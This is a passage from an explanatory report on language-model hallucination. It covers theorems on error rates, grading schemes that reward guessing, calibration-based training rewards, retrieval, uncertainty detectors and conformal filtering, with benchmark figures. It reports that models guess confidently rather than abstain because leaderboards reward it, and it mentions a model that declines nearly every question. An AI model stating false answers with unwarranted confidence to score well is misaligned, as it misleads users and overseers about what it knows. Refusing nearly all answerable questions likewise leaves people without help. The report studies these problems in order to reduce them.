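Karpowicz argues that the conflict arises inside the model, when it combines knowledge from its parts into one answer. He lists four desirable properties: each part's contribution accurately reflects its knowledge, the answer carries no more confidence than the parts supply, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. His theorems state conditions under which no method of combining the parts can have all four.

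He proves this in three settings with different assumptions:

- In an idealised auction, independent parts compete to assert a fact that they all hold. The result follows from the Green–Laffont theorem in economics, which concerns the design of honest bidding systems.
- When the parts give probability forecasts, they have to disagree about how likely the actual outcome was.
- In a simplified transformer, the parts add their scores for each possible token, and no disagreement is necessary.

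The transformer result measures Karpowicz's excess confidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the combined model's probability for an answer and the product of its parts' probabilities. Suppose two parts of a model each give 80% to answer A and 20% to answer B. Adding their scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The products are 0.64 for A and 0.04 for B, so the combined model gives A 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. This is 1.47 times the product for A, and the ratio is the same for B. The measure is therefore the same whichever answer is true, and it can't distinguish a hallucination from a correct statement. It also changes if someone divides the same model into different parts.

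Karpowicz acknowledges many of these limits, although his title suggests a considerably stronger result. He writes that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, that the theorems don't prove that every model or query must fail, and that the three settings may not share a single mechanism. In his two other settings, the conflict disappears when the parts don't compete or disagree.

His main example also shows how much his conclusion depends on what counts as a failure. In it, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. The model could reply with exactly that, but Karpowicz objects that users may find this less satisfying than an invented agreement with a 15% cut in tariffs. For a lawyer or a doctor, the honest reply is clearly better, and the theorems don't rule it out.

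### Rates, mere existence and abstention

Only the singleton bound and Guo and Li's theorem give error rates for arbitrary facts. A developer can estimate the singleton rate from the training text, but nobody knows how to find the number of bits per fact in a large model without further experiments. Panigrahi and colleagues derive rates for collections they constructed for the purpose. The diagonal argument and the results on full breadth show only that errors exist, and would hold even for a model that erred once in a billion answers. None of these proofs explains why an assistant that could abstain guesses instead.

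| Result | What it establishes | Can a model escape by abstaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound | A minimum error rate for calibrated base models | Yes |
| Guo and Li | A minimum rate of false acceptances for a given number of bits per fact | Largely, if it also rejects some facts it was trained on |
| Xu and colleagues | Every model is wrong about some questions | No, because abstaining counts as an error |
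| Kalavasis and colleagues | For many collections, full breadth requires some errors | Yes, by covering less |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | A minimum error rate for certain uncountable collections | The game doesn't allow it |
| Karpowicz | Excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer | Yes, by giving a less complete answer |

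## How training and grading reward guessing

An assistant can avoid the pretraining bound by saying "I don't know", yet many assistants guess instead. Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on how people test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, and they often reward correct answers in much the same way during post-training.

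### Why a guess can't lose

If p is the probability that a model's best answer is right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right, which raises its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but also produces about 997 false statements. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

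In an OpenAI post from September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

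For the *Nature* version of their paper, the researchers ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again, with and without an instruction to make their best guess. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It also raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. If the instruction didn't change the answers GPT-5-mini was already giving, only about 9% of its new answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly, but an accuracy score counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

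### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to see how common this kind of grading is. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields).

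The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably score the same. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even the one benchmark that gives some credit for abstaining may reward a guess more.

This sample of ten tests is small, and the researchers selected it themselves. One of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities, draws on a collection of hundreds of tests, including some where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But developers advertise their models with scores from many of the ten, so the sample probably covers the tests that matter most to them.

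The survey shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how strongly they respond to it. They seem to have considerable freedom in how they respond, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. Google and Anthropic presumably face similar pressure from leaderboards, so grading alone can't explain the difference.

### Scoring against a stated threshold

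Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and scoring the response as follows:

- correct answer: 1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should answer only when it is more than t confident. For a model that is 60% sure, the scores are:

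| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model breaks even at two-thirds confidence, so one that was 70% sure would gain on average by answering, even though the instructions set the threshold at 75%. The *Nature* version corrects the error.

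A tester can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t = 0.75 and a model is 60% sure of its answer, answering has an expected score of 0.6, while abstaining scores 0.75. Kalai and colleagues used this scoring in their experiments because they found it easier to understand.

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The new part of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues is an open rubric, which tells the model the threshold. If a test doesn't state its threshold, a model that rarely abstains will do best under small penalties, and one that often abstains will do best under large penalties. If the test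 states it, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can measure it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. They also want the thresholds added to popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

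### The open-rubric experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a simple method for reducing errors worth adopting. They gave four leading models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With the method on, a model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty 1, threshold hidden | Score with penalty 1, threshold stated |
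|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | ≈28% → ≈9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | ≈44% → ≈14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | ≈47% → ≈15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | ≈30% → ≈20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

*The first figure is without the agreement check and the second is with it. The columns for correct and wrong answers are for questions with no stated threshold. Values marked ≈ follow by subtraction from the published scores.*

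The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's false answers and lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, but one who used a penalty of 1 for false answers would adopt it for all four models.

The table also shows that the penalty reverses the incentive even when the threshold is hidden. Stating the threshold mostly helped the models without the check, but the gains varied widely. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

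Kalai and colleagues also report that under open rubrics the method helped at every threshold, including zero, where the score is just accuracy. At zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which raised accuracy by one or two points. This gain shows that a model can use a second answer in whichever way the rubric rewards, not that abstaining improved accuracy.

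All four models were overconfident at the higher thresholds. With penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative even though the instructions stated the rubric, so a model that abstained from every question would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions had set 75% confidence as the minimum for answering.

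### How post-training can damage calibration

A model can follow a confidence threshold only if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. OpenAI's histograms showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until it went through reinforcement learning. This was early evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable.

One likely reason is that pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose that the evidence supports three possible dates for an event, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest if the model gives the dates exactly those probabilities. If it picks dates at those rates, it is right

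0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the time. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others favours always picking the first date, which is right 50% of the time. Training then pushes the probability of that date towards 100%, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs.

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, an answer gets the same reward whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence in it.

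Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from several paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. To compute their main measure, expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

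On HotpotQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, but mainly because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other tests, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, the calibration error on both HotpotQA and the other tests was almost exactly equal to the share of wrong answers, as one would expect if the model claimed to be nearly certain of everything. Its confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

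This was a small model, but larger ones seem to have the same tendency. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, when none got more than 30% of the questions right. Errors that large mean the models were highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong. The questions are exceptionally hard, so models are probably less overconfident in everyday use.

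### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that overconfidence costs the model points. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

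p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model that states 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average. It could score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining would create a similar problem, even with the other term kept. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then average about −0.19, while the obviously wrong answer would still score 0.

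Damani and colleagues trained separate models on HotpotQA and on 15,000 mathematics problems, and tested each on its own subject and on others:

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
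| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR improved calibration in every case and lowered accuracy on the training subject by less than a point. For the last row, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. This model had the lowest calibration error of the mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was almost 9 points lower than with the ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that this fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

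Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty explains only a small part of the improvement. The same request lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. The RLCR model scored 0.09 without written analysis. A second model trained to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well as the full RLCR method, at 0.07, but running two models takes more computation.

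RLCR doesn't reduce false answers by itself. The HotpotQA model still got about 38% of its answers wrong, and software would have to withhold low-confidence answers to turn them into abstentions. That would work less well on unfamiliar subjects, where the calibration error of 0.21 is still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

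Other researchers have found the same difficulty with unfamiliar subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with a reward based only on the Brier score. On the two sets of trivia questions used in training, its calibration error fell from 42% to 16%. On school mathematics problems it rose slightly, from 32% to 33%, although the model became better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward as RLCR and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, in the hope of improving calibration without losing much accuracy.

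### Rewarding abstention

A simpler method is to reward abstention directly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained a second model with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Their training procedure samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". Under the two-way reward both get −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores higher, and training makes it more likely. But if most of the sampled answers to a question are right, the abstention falls below the average and becomes less likely. Answering and abstaining break even at a 50% chance of being right, as on AA-Omniscience.

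These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents to consult:

| Test | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 57.2% → 16.3% | 42.8% → 38.7% | 0% → 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | 52.6% → 30.9% | 47.4% → 43.8% | 0% → 25.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.8% → 18.9% | 40.2% → 33.2% | 0% → 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 83.6% → 16.0% | 16.4% → 8.2% | 0% → 75.8% |
| Average | 63.3% → 20.5% | 36.7% → 31.0% | 0% → 48.5% |

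*The first figure is for the two-way reward and the second for the three-way reward. The last column follows by subtraction.*

Wei and colleagues call the share of wrong responses the hallucination rate, which this report calls the error rate. On average, the three-way reward removed 7.5 wrong answers for every correct answer lost. Most of that loss was a missed improvement, because the model's accuracy fell only about a point, from 32.1% before any of this training to 31.0% after it. Accuracy fell further for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 22.7% before training to 18.6% with the three-way reward, while the two-way reward raised it to 28.6%.

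Even after training, about 40% of the Llama model's definite answers were false. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, about two-thirds were. Since an error lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, the model would have scored higher on MuSiQue by always abstaining.

Wei and colleagues also tried teaching abstention by example. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was correct, they changed the training answer to "I don't know". With this method, Qwen's error rate was 11.3%, slightly below the 12.9% it reached with the three-way reward, but it answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, compared with 18.6% with the reward. Reinforcement learning seems better at teaching a model when to abstain, perhaps because it keeps comparing abstentions with the model's current answers. Both models in the study are small, though, so the results may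 not carry over to the largest assistants.

### Objections to threshold scoring

Many users would prefer a guess to "I don't know". Someone trying to remember the name of a film may want a suggestion that has a 30% chance of being right, because checking it takes a few seconds. Threshold scoring can allow for this with a low t, but it treats "possibly *Vertigo*, though I'm not sure" the same as an answer given without any hedge. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are too simple and would like tests to handle hedged answers as well. None of these experiments measured what users want, so they can't show whether a more cautious assistant would lose customers.

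The right threshold also depends on the use. If a correct answer is worth B to the user and a false one does harm H, both compared with an abstention, answering is worthwhile when

p > H / (B + H)

If a false answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering should be 90%. Stating the threshold lets test designers cover many uses without choosing between them. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely include a threshold in their questions, so even an assistant that follows stated thresholds perfectly would need a sensible default. The developer of a legal research tool could set a threshold in the tool's standing instructions, but a general-purpose chatbot would have to infer one from the conversation. The open-rubric experiment didn't test whether models can do this.

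Penalties might also produce models that abstain too often. In principle the scoring discourages this, because a model that abstains when its confidence is above t loses points on average. The discouragement is weak at high thresholds, where always abstaining would have outscored all four leading models. A developer who trained only for t = 0.9 could produce a model like MiniCPM5-1B, which declines nearly every question. Reporting scores at several thresholds, including zero, would expose such a model.

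Better grading can't add knowledge, so at best it turns errors into abstentions. It also can't help a model whose confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If such a model is right 60% of the time, its best strategy at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 is to abstain on every question. However, detecting a gap in a model's knowledge can be easier than filling it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence in the answer.

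### Changes in scoring since 2025

Developers and testing companies now report more about errors and abstentions, but mostly in separate tests. AA-Omniscience comes close to an open rubric because it penalizes errors and instructs models to admit when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, without giving numerical values.

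The main benchmarks show much less sign of change. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error, but its primary measure is still accuracy. Developers often quote plain accuracy for SimpleQA too, although it is designed to count abstentions separately. The survey in the *Nature* version relies on leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, so it can't show whether scoring on any of the ten benchmarks has changed since. Published results with stated thresholds also seem rare outside the researchers' own experiment.

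The argument has been slow to affect practice, even at OpenAI. The company published its case against rewarding guesses in September 2025, but in April 2026 GPT-5.5 was still guessing on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer.

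## Retrieval, error detection and statistical guarantees

Better grading can teach a model to abstain, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks. Retrieval can supply some of them by letting the model search for documents before it answers. Developers can also add software that flags doubtful claims, or delete claims until a chosen share of answers contains no errors. These methods prevent many false statements, but a lawyer or a doctor still has to check the result.

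### From a question to a citation

Suppose a user asks which university gave Rosa Lindqvist her doctorate. A typical system answers in five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The model turns the question into a search query. If the query leaves out her profession, the search may find someone else with the same name.
2. A search program looks for documents that match the query in wording or meaning. It can't find an obituary that is behind a paywall or missing from its collection.
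3. The program cuts the documents into passages and keeps those that match best. It may keep a passage about her teaching at Uppsala and drop the one about her doctorate.
4. The model reads the passages and writes an answer. It may confuse the university where she taught with the one where she studied, or fill a gap from memory.
5. The model adds a citation. The link may lead to a real obituary that doesn't mention a doctorate.

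If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 77% of the time.

Some questions need several searches, because one document supplies the name to look up next. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that searches up to three times. Before each new search, a model rewrites the query using the first 1,200 characters of at most five documents. The new query therefore omits names that appear only later in a document, and a mistake in the first search can lead later searches to the wrong person.

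Model size matters much less when the model receives the right document. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the Wikipedia pages of little-known people and asked for their biographies. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But because the researchers supplied the correct page, they did not test the first three steps.

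### Error rates with and without search

A strong model with a search engine makes few errors on well-documented subjects. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, of 1.1% and 1.4% on two sets of LongFact questions and 3.7% on the FActScore biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates of 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% on the same tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions are faulty.

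Fan and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, with questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had two follow-up questions, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a judging program fetched the sources, including PDFs, and failed any claim whose source did not exist or did not support it.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
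|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

*The first figure is the failure rate without web search and the second is with it. The programming figures count whole responses, and the others count claims.*

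Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the rate was still nearly a third. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where its hallucination rate rose slightly. That rise may be due to chance, because changing only the amount of reasoning moved the rate between 25.7% and 33.5%.

These rates probably overstate how often the models were wrong, since a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The judging program also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time about whether the reference was right and 88% of the time about whether the reference supported the claim. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

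Search was much better at preventing bad references than at making models use good ones correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. That share barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47% to 46%, but fell from 45% to 23% for Claude. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and that GPT cited more research papers while Claude cited more encyclopedias. A model with access to only a paper's title and abstract can easily cite it for a detail the paper doesn't contain.

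### Measuring a model's uncertainty

A detector scores each claim or answer for how likely it is to be false and flags those above a cut-off. Much current work starts from semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024 to detect hallucinations. As Karpowicz explains, it measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. The software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

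semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

In the simplest version, p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose a model is asked for Rosa Lindqvist's birthday ten times and answers 14 March four times, 2 May three times and 9 June three times. The semantic entropy is about 1.57 bits. If all ten answers mean 14 March, the entropy is zero, even if the wording varies.

Asking every question ten times is expensive. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a score that needs only one answer. At each token, they measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They then compare the answer's average and highest values with those of tokens in answers known to be correct:

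score = √[F(average entropy) · F(highest entropy)]

F(x) is the share of the correct answers' tokens that have an entropy of x or less. An answer whose average entropy is at the 80th percentile and whose highest is at the 99th scores about 0.89. Across eight question-answering tests and ten models, Villani and colleagues found that this score performed better than other methods that need one answer and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several. Most of the models were small or old, and the newest was GPT-4.1.

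One proof shows that a score based on token entropy will almost certainly detect a false answer if the answer is long enough. The proof assumes that the entropies of different tokens are independent and that false answers have higher entropy than true ones. The second assumption is the main weakness of all such detectors, because a model can generate a false answer with very low entropy.

### Errors made with confidence

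Suppose hundreds of web pages copied the wrong birthday for Rosa Lindqvist, and the model learned it from them. If asked ten times, it would give the same wrong date each time, so the semantic entropy would be zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows. Limited memory could have a similar effect, since Guo and Li's theorem describes models that give some false claims exactly the same score as true ones. A detector that uses only the model's probabilities can't distinguish such false claims from true ones.

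Errors that pass an agreement check seem to be common. In Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiment, GPT-5 still got about 14% of the questions wrong with the check in place, and roughly a quarter of the answers that passed it were false.

One false claim can also make the next look more certain. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy in runs of consecutive false claims by four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower on later claims in a run than on the first, and later claims outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one. For example, once a model has falsely written that Rosa Lindqvist studied at Uppsala, it might assign a high probability to the false claim that her supervisor worked there. Chakrabarti calls detectors blind to these errors, which is probably too strong, because the comparison covers only false claims and doesn't show how many of them a detector would miss.

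Checking a claim against a document avoids this problem, because the document doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Chen and colleagues tested small programs that judge whether a passage implies a claim. One with 184 million parameters matched or outperformed much larger language models that rated the claims using the same passage. By the paper's estimates, it needed about one-thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b would use for a single rating. But such a checker relies on the document it is given, so any error in the search can make its judgment wrong.

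### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims and passes 90% of the true ones. Of 1,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| False | 45 | 5 |
| True | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged claims, about a third, are false. Of the 860 claims that pass, five, or about 0.6%, are false. That is a large improvement on 5%, but a document with 60 claims still has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim that the detector missed. To reduce that chance below 1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.7% of false claims.

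False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 1% of claims are false, the same detector produces 108 flags per 1,000 claims, of which only nine are real errors. People who find that eleven out of twelve flags are mistaken may stop reading them carefully. Adding a second detector helps less if it also relies on the model's uncertainty, since both will tend to miss the same confident errors.

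### Karbasi and colleagues' theorem

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether any detector could work in general. They used a version of Gold's game in which an adversary reveals true statements one at a time. The detector can also check whether the model would ever produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model produces anything false, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

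Gold's argument about whole numbers with an unknown starting point also applies to error detection. Suppose the model produces every whole number, including the negative ones. While the adversary reveals only 0, 1, 2 and so on, the true numbers might start at 0, so the detector must eventually report that the model errs. The adversary can then reveal −1 and repeat the process, as in Gold's game. If it continues this way through every whole number, the model never errs, but the detector keeps falsely reporting errors forever.

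Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucinations can be detected from correct examples alone only if a learner could also identify the true set from those examples. Few collections of candidate true sets allow that. If the examples also include false statements labelled as such, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the labelled errors, and any error the model makes will eventually appear among them.

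This supports training detectors on labelled errors, but we can infer little from it about how well a practical detector can do. The positive result assumes that the labels eventually cover every possible statement, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable detector would need. The theorem is also about whether a model ever errs, not which of its claims are false, so a model that errs once in a trillion answers counts the same as one that errs constantly. A detector that looks up birthdays in a register also has information that the theorem's detector lacks.

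### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use an imperfect detector but control how often its mistakes reach the user. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied them to written answers. A developer first chooses α, the share of answers that may contain a false claim, and then follows four steps:

1. Collect n answers of the kind the system will give, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
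2. Give every claim a score, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below that cut-off.

The result is

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 answers and α = 10%, k is 90. If the new answer resembles the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that this cut-off is among the lowest 90, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds for any score, but if the score separates true claims from false ones poorly, the filter also deletes many true claims.

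Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three tests. To score a claim, they generated five more answers and counted how many contained it. On biographies, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 had described four people with that name, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist.

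The losses can be much larger. Rehman and Yeh tried the method on their multi-search system with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without filtering, the sources supported every claim in 56% to 76% of answers. With a 95% target, that share rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of claims and left 49% to 90% of answers empty.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so meeting the 95% target is little evidence that the answers users see are accurate. In the worst case, only 9.7% of answers had any content, and at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. At least 29% of the answers with content therefore contained one, which may be hardly better than the rate without the filter. Part of the problem is that Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time. With a 95% target, this makes k equal to 30, so the worst answer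 sets the cut-off for all the others. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether the sources supported them.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to lose less useful content by favouring answers whose claims all score well, instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports that the answers are more useful at the same level of factuality, especially when claims depend on one another. In a mathematical proof, for example, deleting one step can make the rest useless.

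The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of a clinic's notes cover routine cases and the rest cover unusual ones. If 2% of the routine notes and 32% of the others contain an error, the overall rate is the guaranteed 5%, but notes about patients with rare diseases are much more likely to contain an error.

Even a guarantee that holds on average can fail if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including such claims in the calibration data brought the share back to the target but produced many more empty answers.

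Fairly minor changes to the system can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only how randomly eight small models chose their words and how precisely the software stored their parameters. Calibration under the old settings then substantially overstated the models' reliability. A developer would have to recalibrate with newly labelled answers after each such change. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a failed search undermines a guarantee that relies on the retrieved evidence, and that a stricter cut-off can't make up for an unreliable score.

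### Court filings and clinical notes

The simplest and most dependable check on a court filing is to use ordinary database software to confirm that each cited case exists and contains the quoted words. This would have caught the 14 invented cases in Feldman's brief. It is much harder to check automatically whether a real decision supports the argument, and retrieval often fails at this point.

A conformal filter could in principle guarantee that 99% of briefs contain no false claim, but it would require at least 99 fully checked briefs of the same kind and might delete most of the argument. Detectors are more useful for deciding which passages need the closest reading. With either tool, the lawyer still has to read every cited case, confirm that it supports the point and remains good law, and look for contrary decisions that the search missed.

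A clinical note has a single source, the consultation. If the clinic records the consultation, a checker can compare every statement in the note with the transcript. The checker should flag doubtful statements instead of deleting them, because deleting "allergic to penicillin" makes the note more dangerous, even though no false claim remains.

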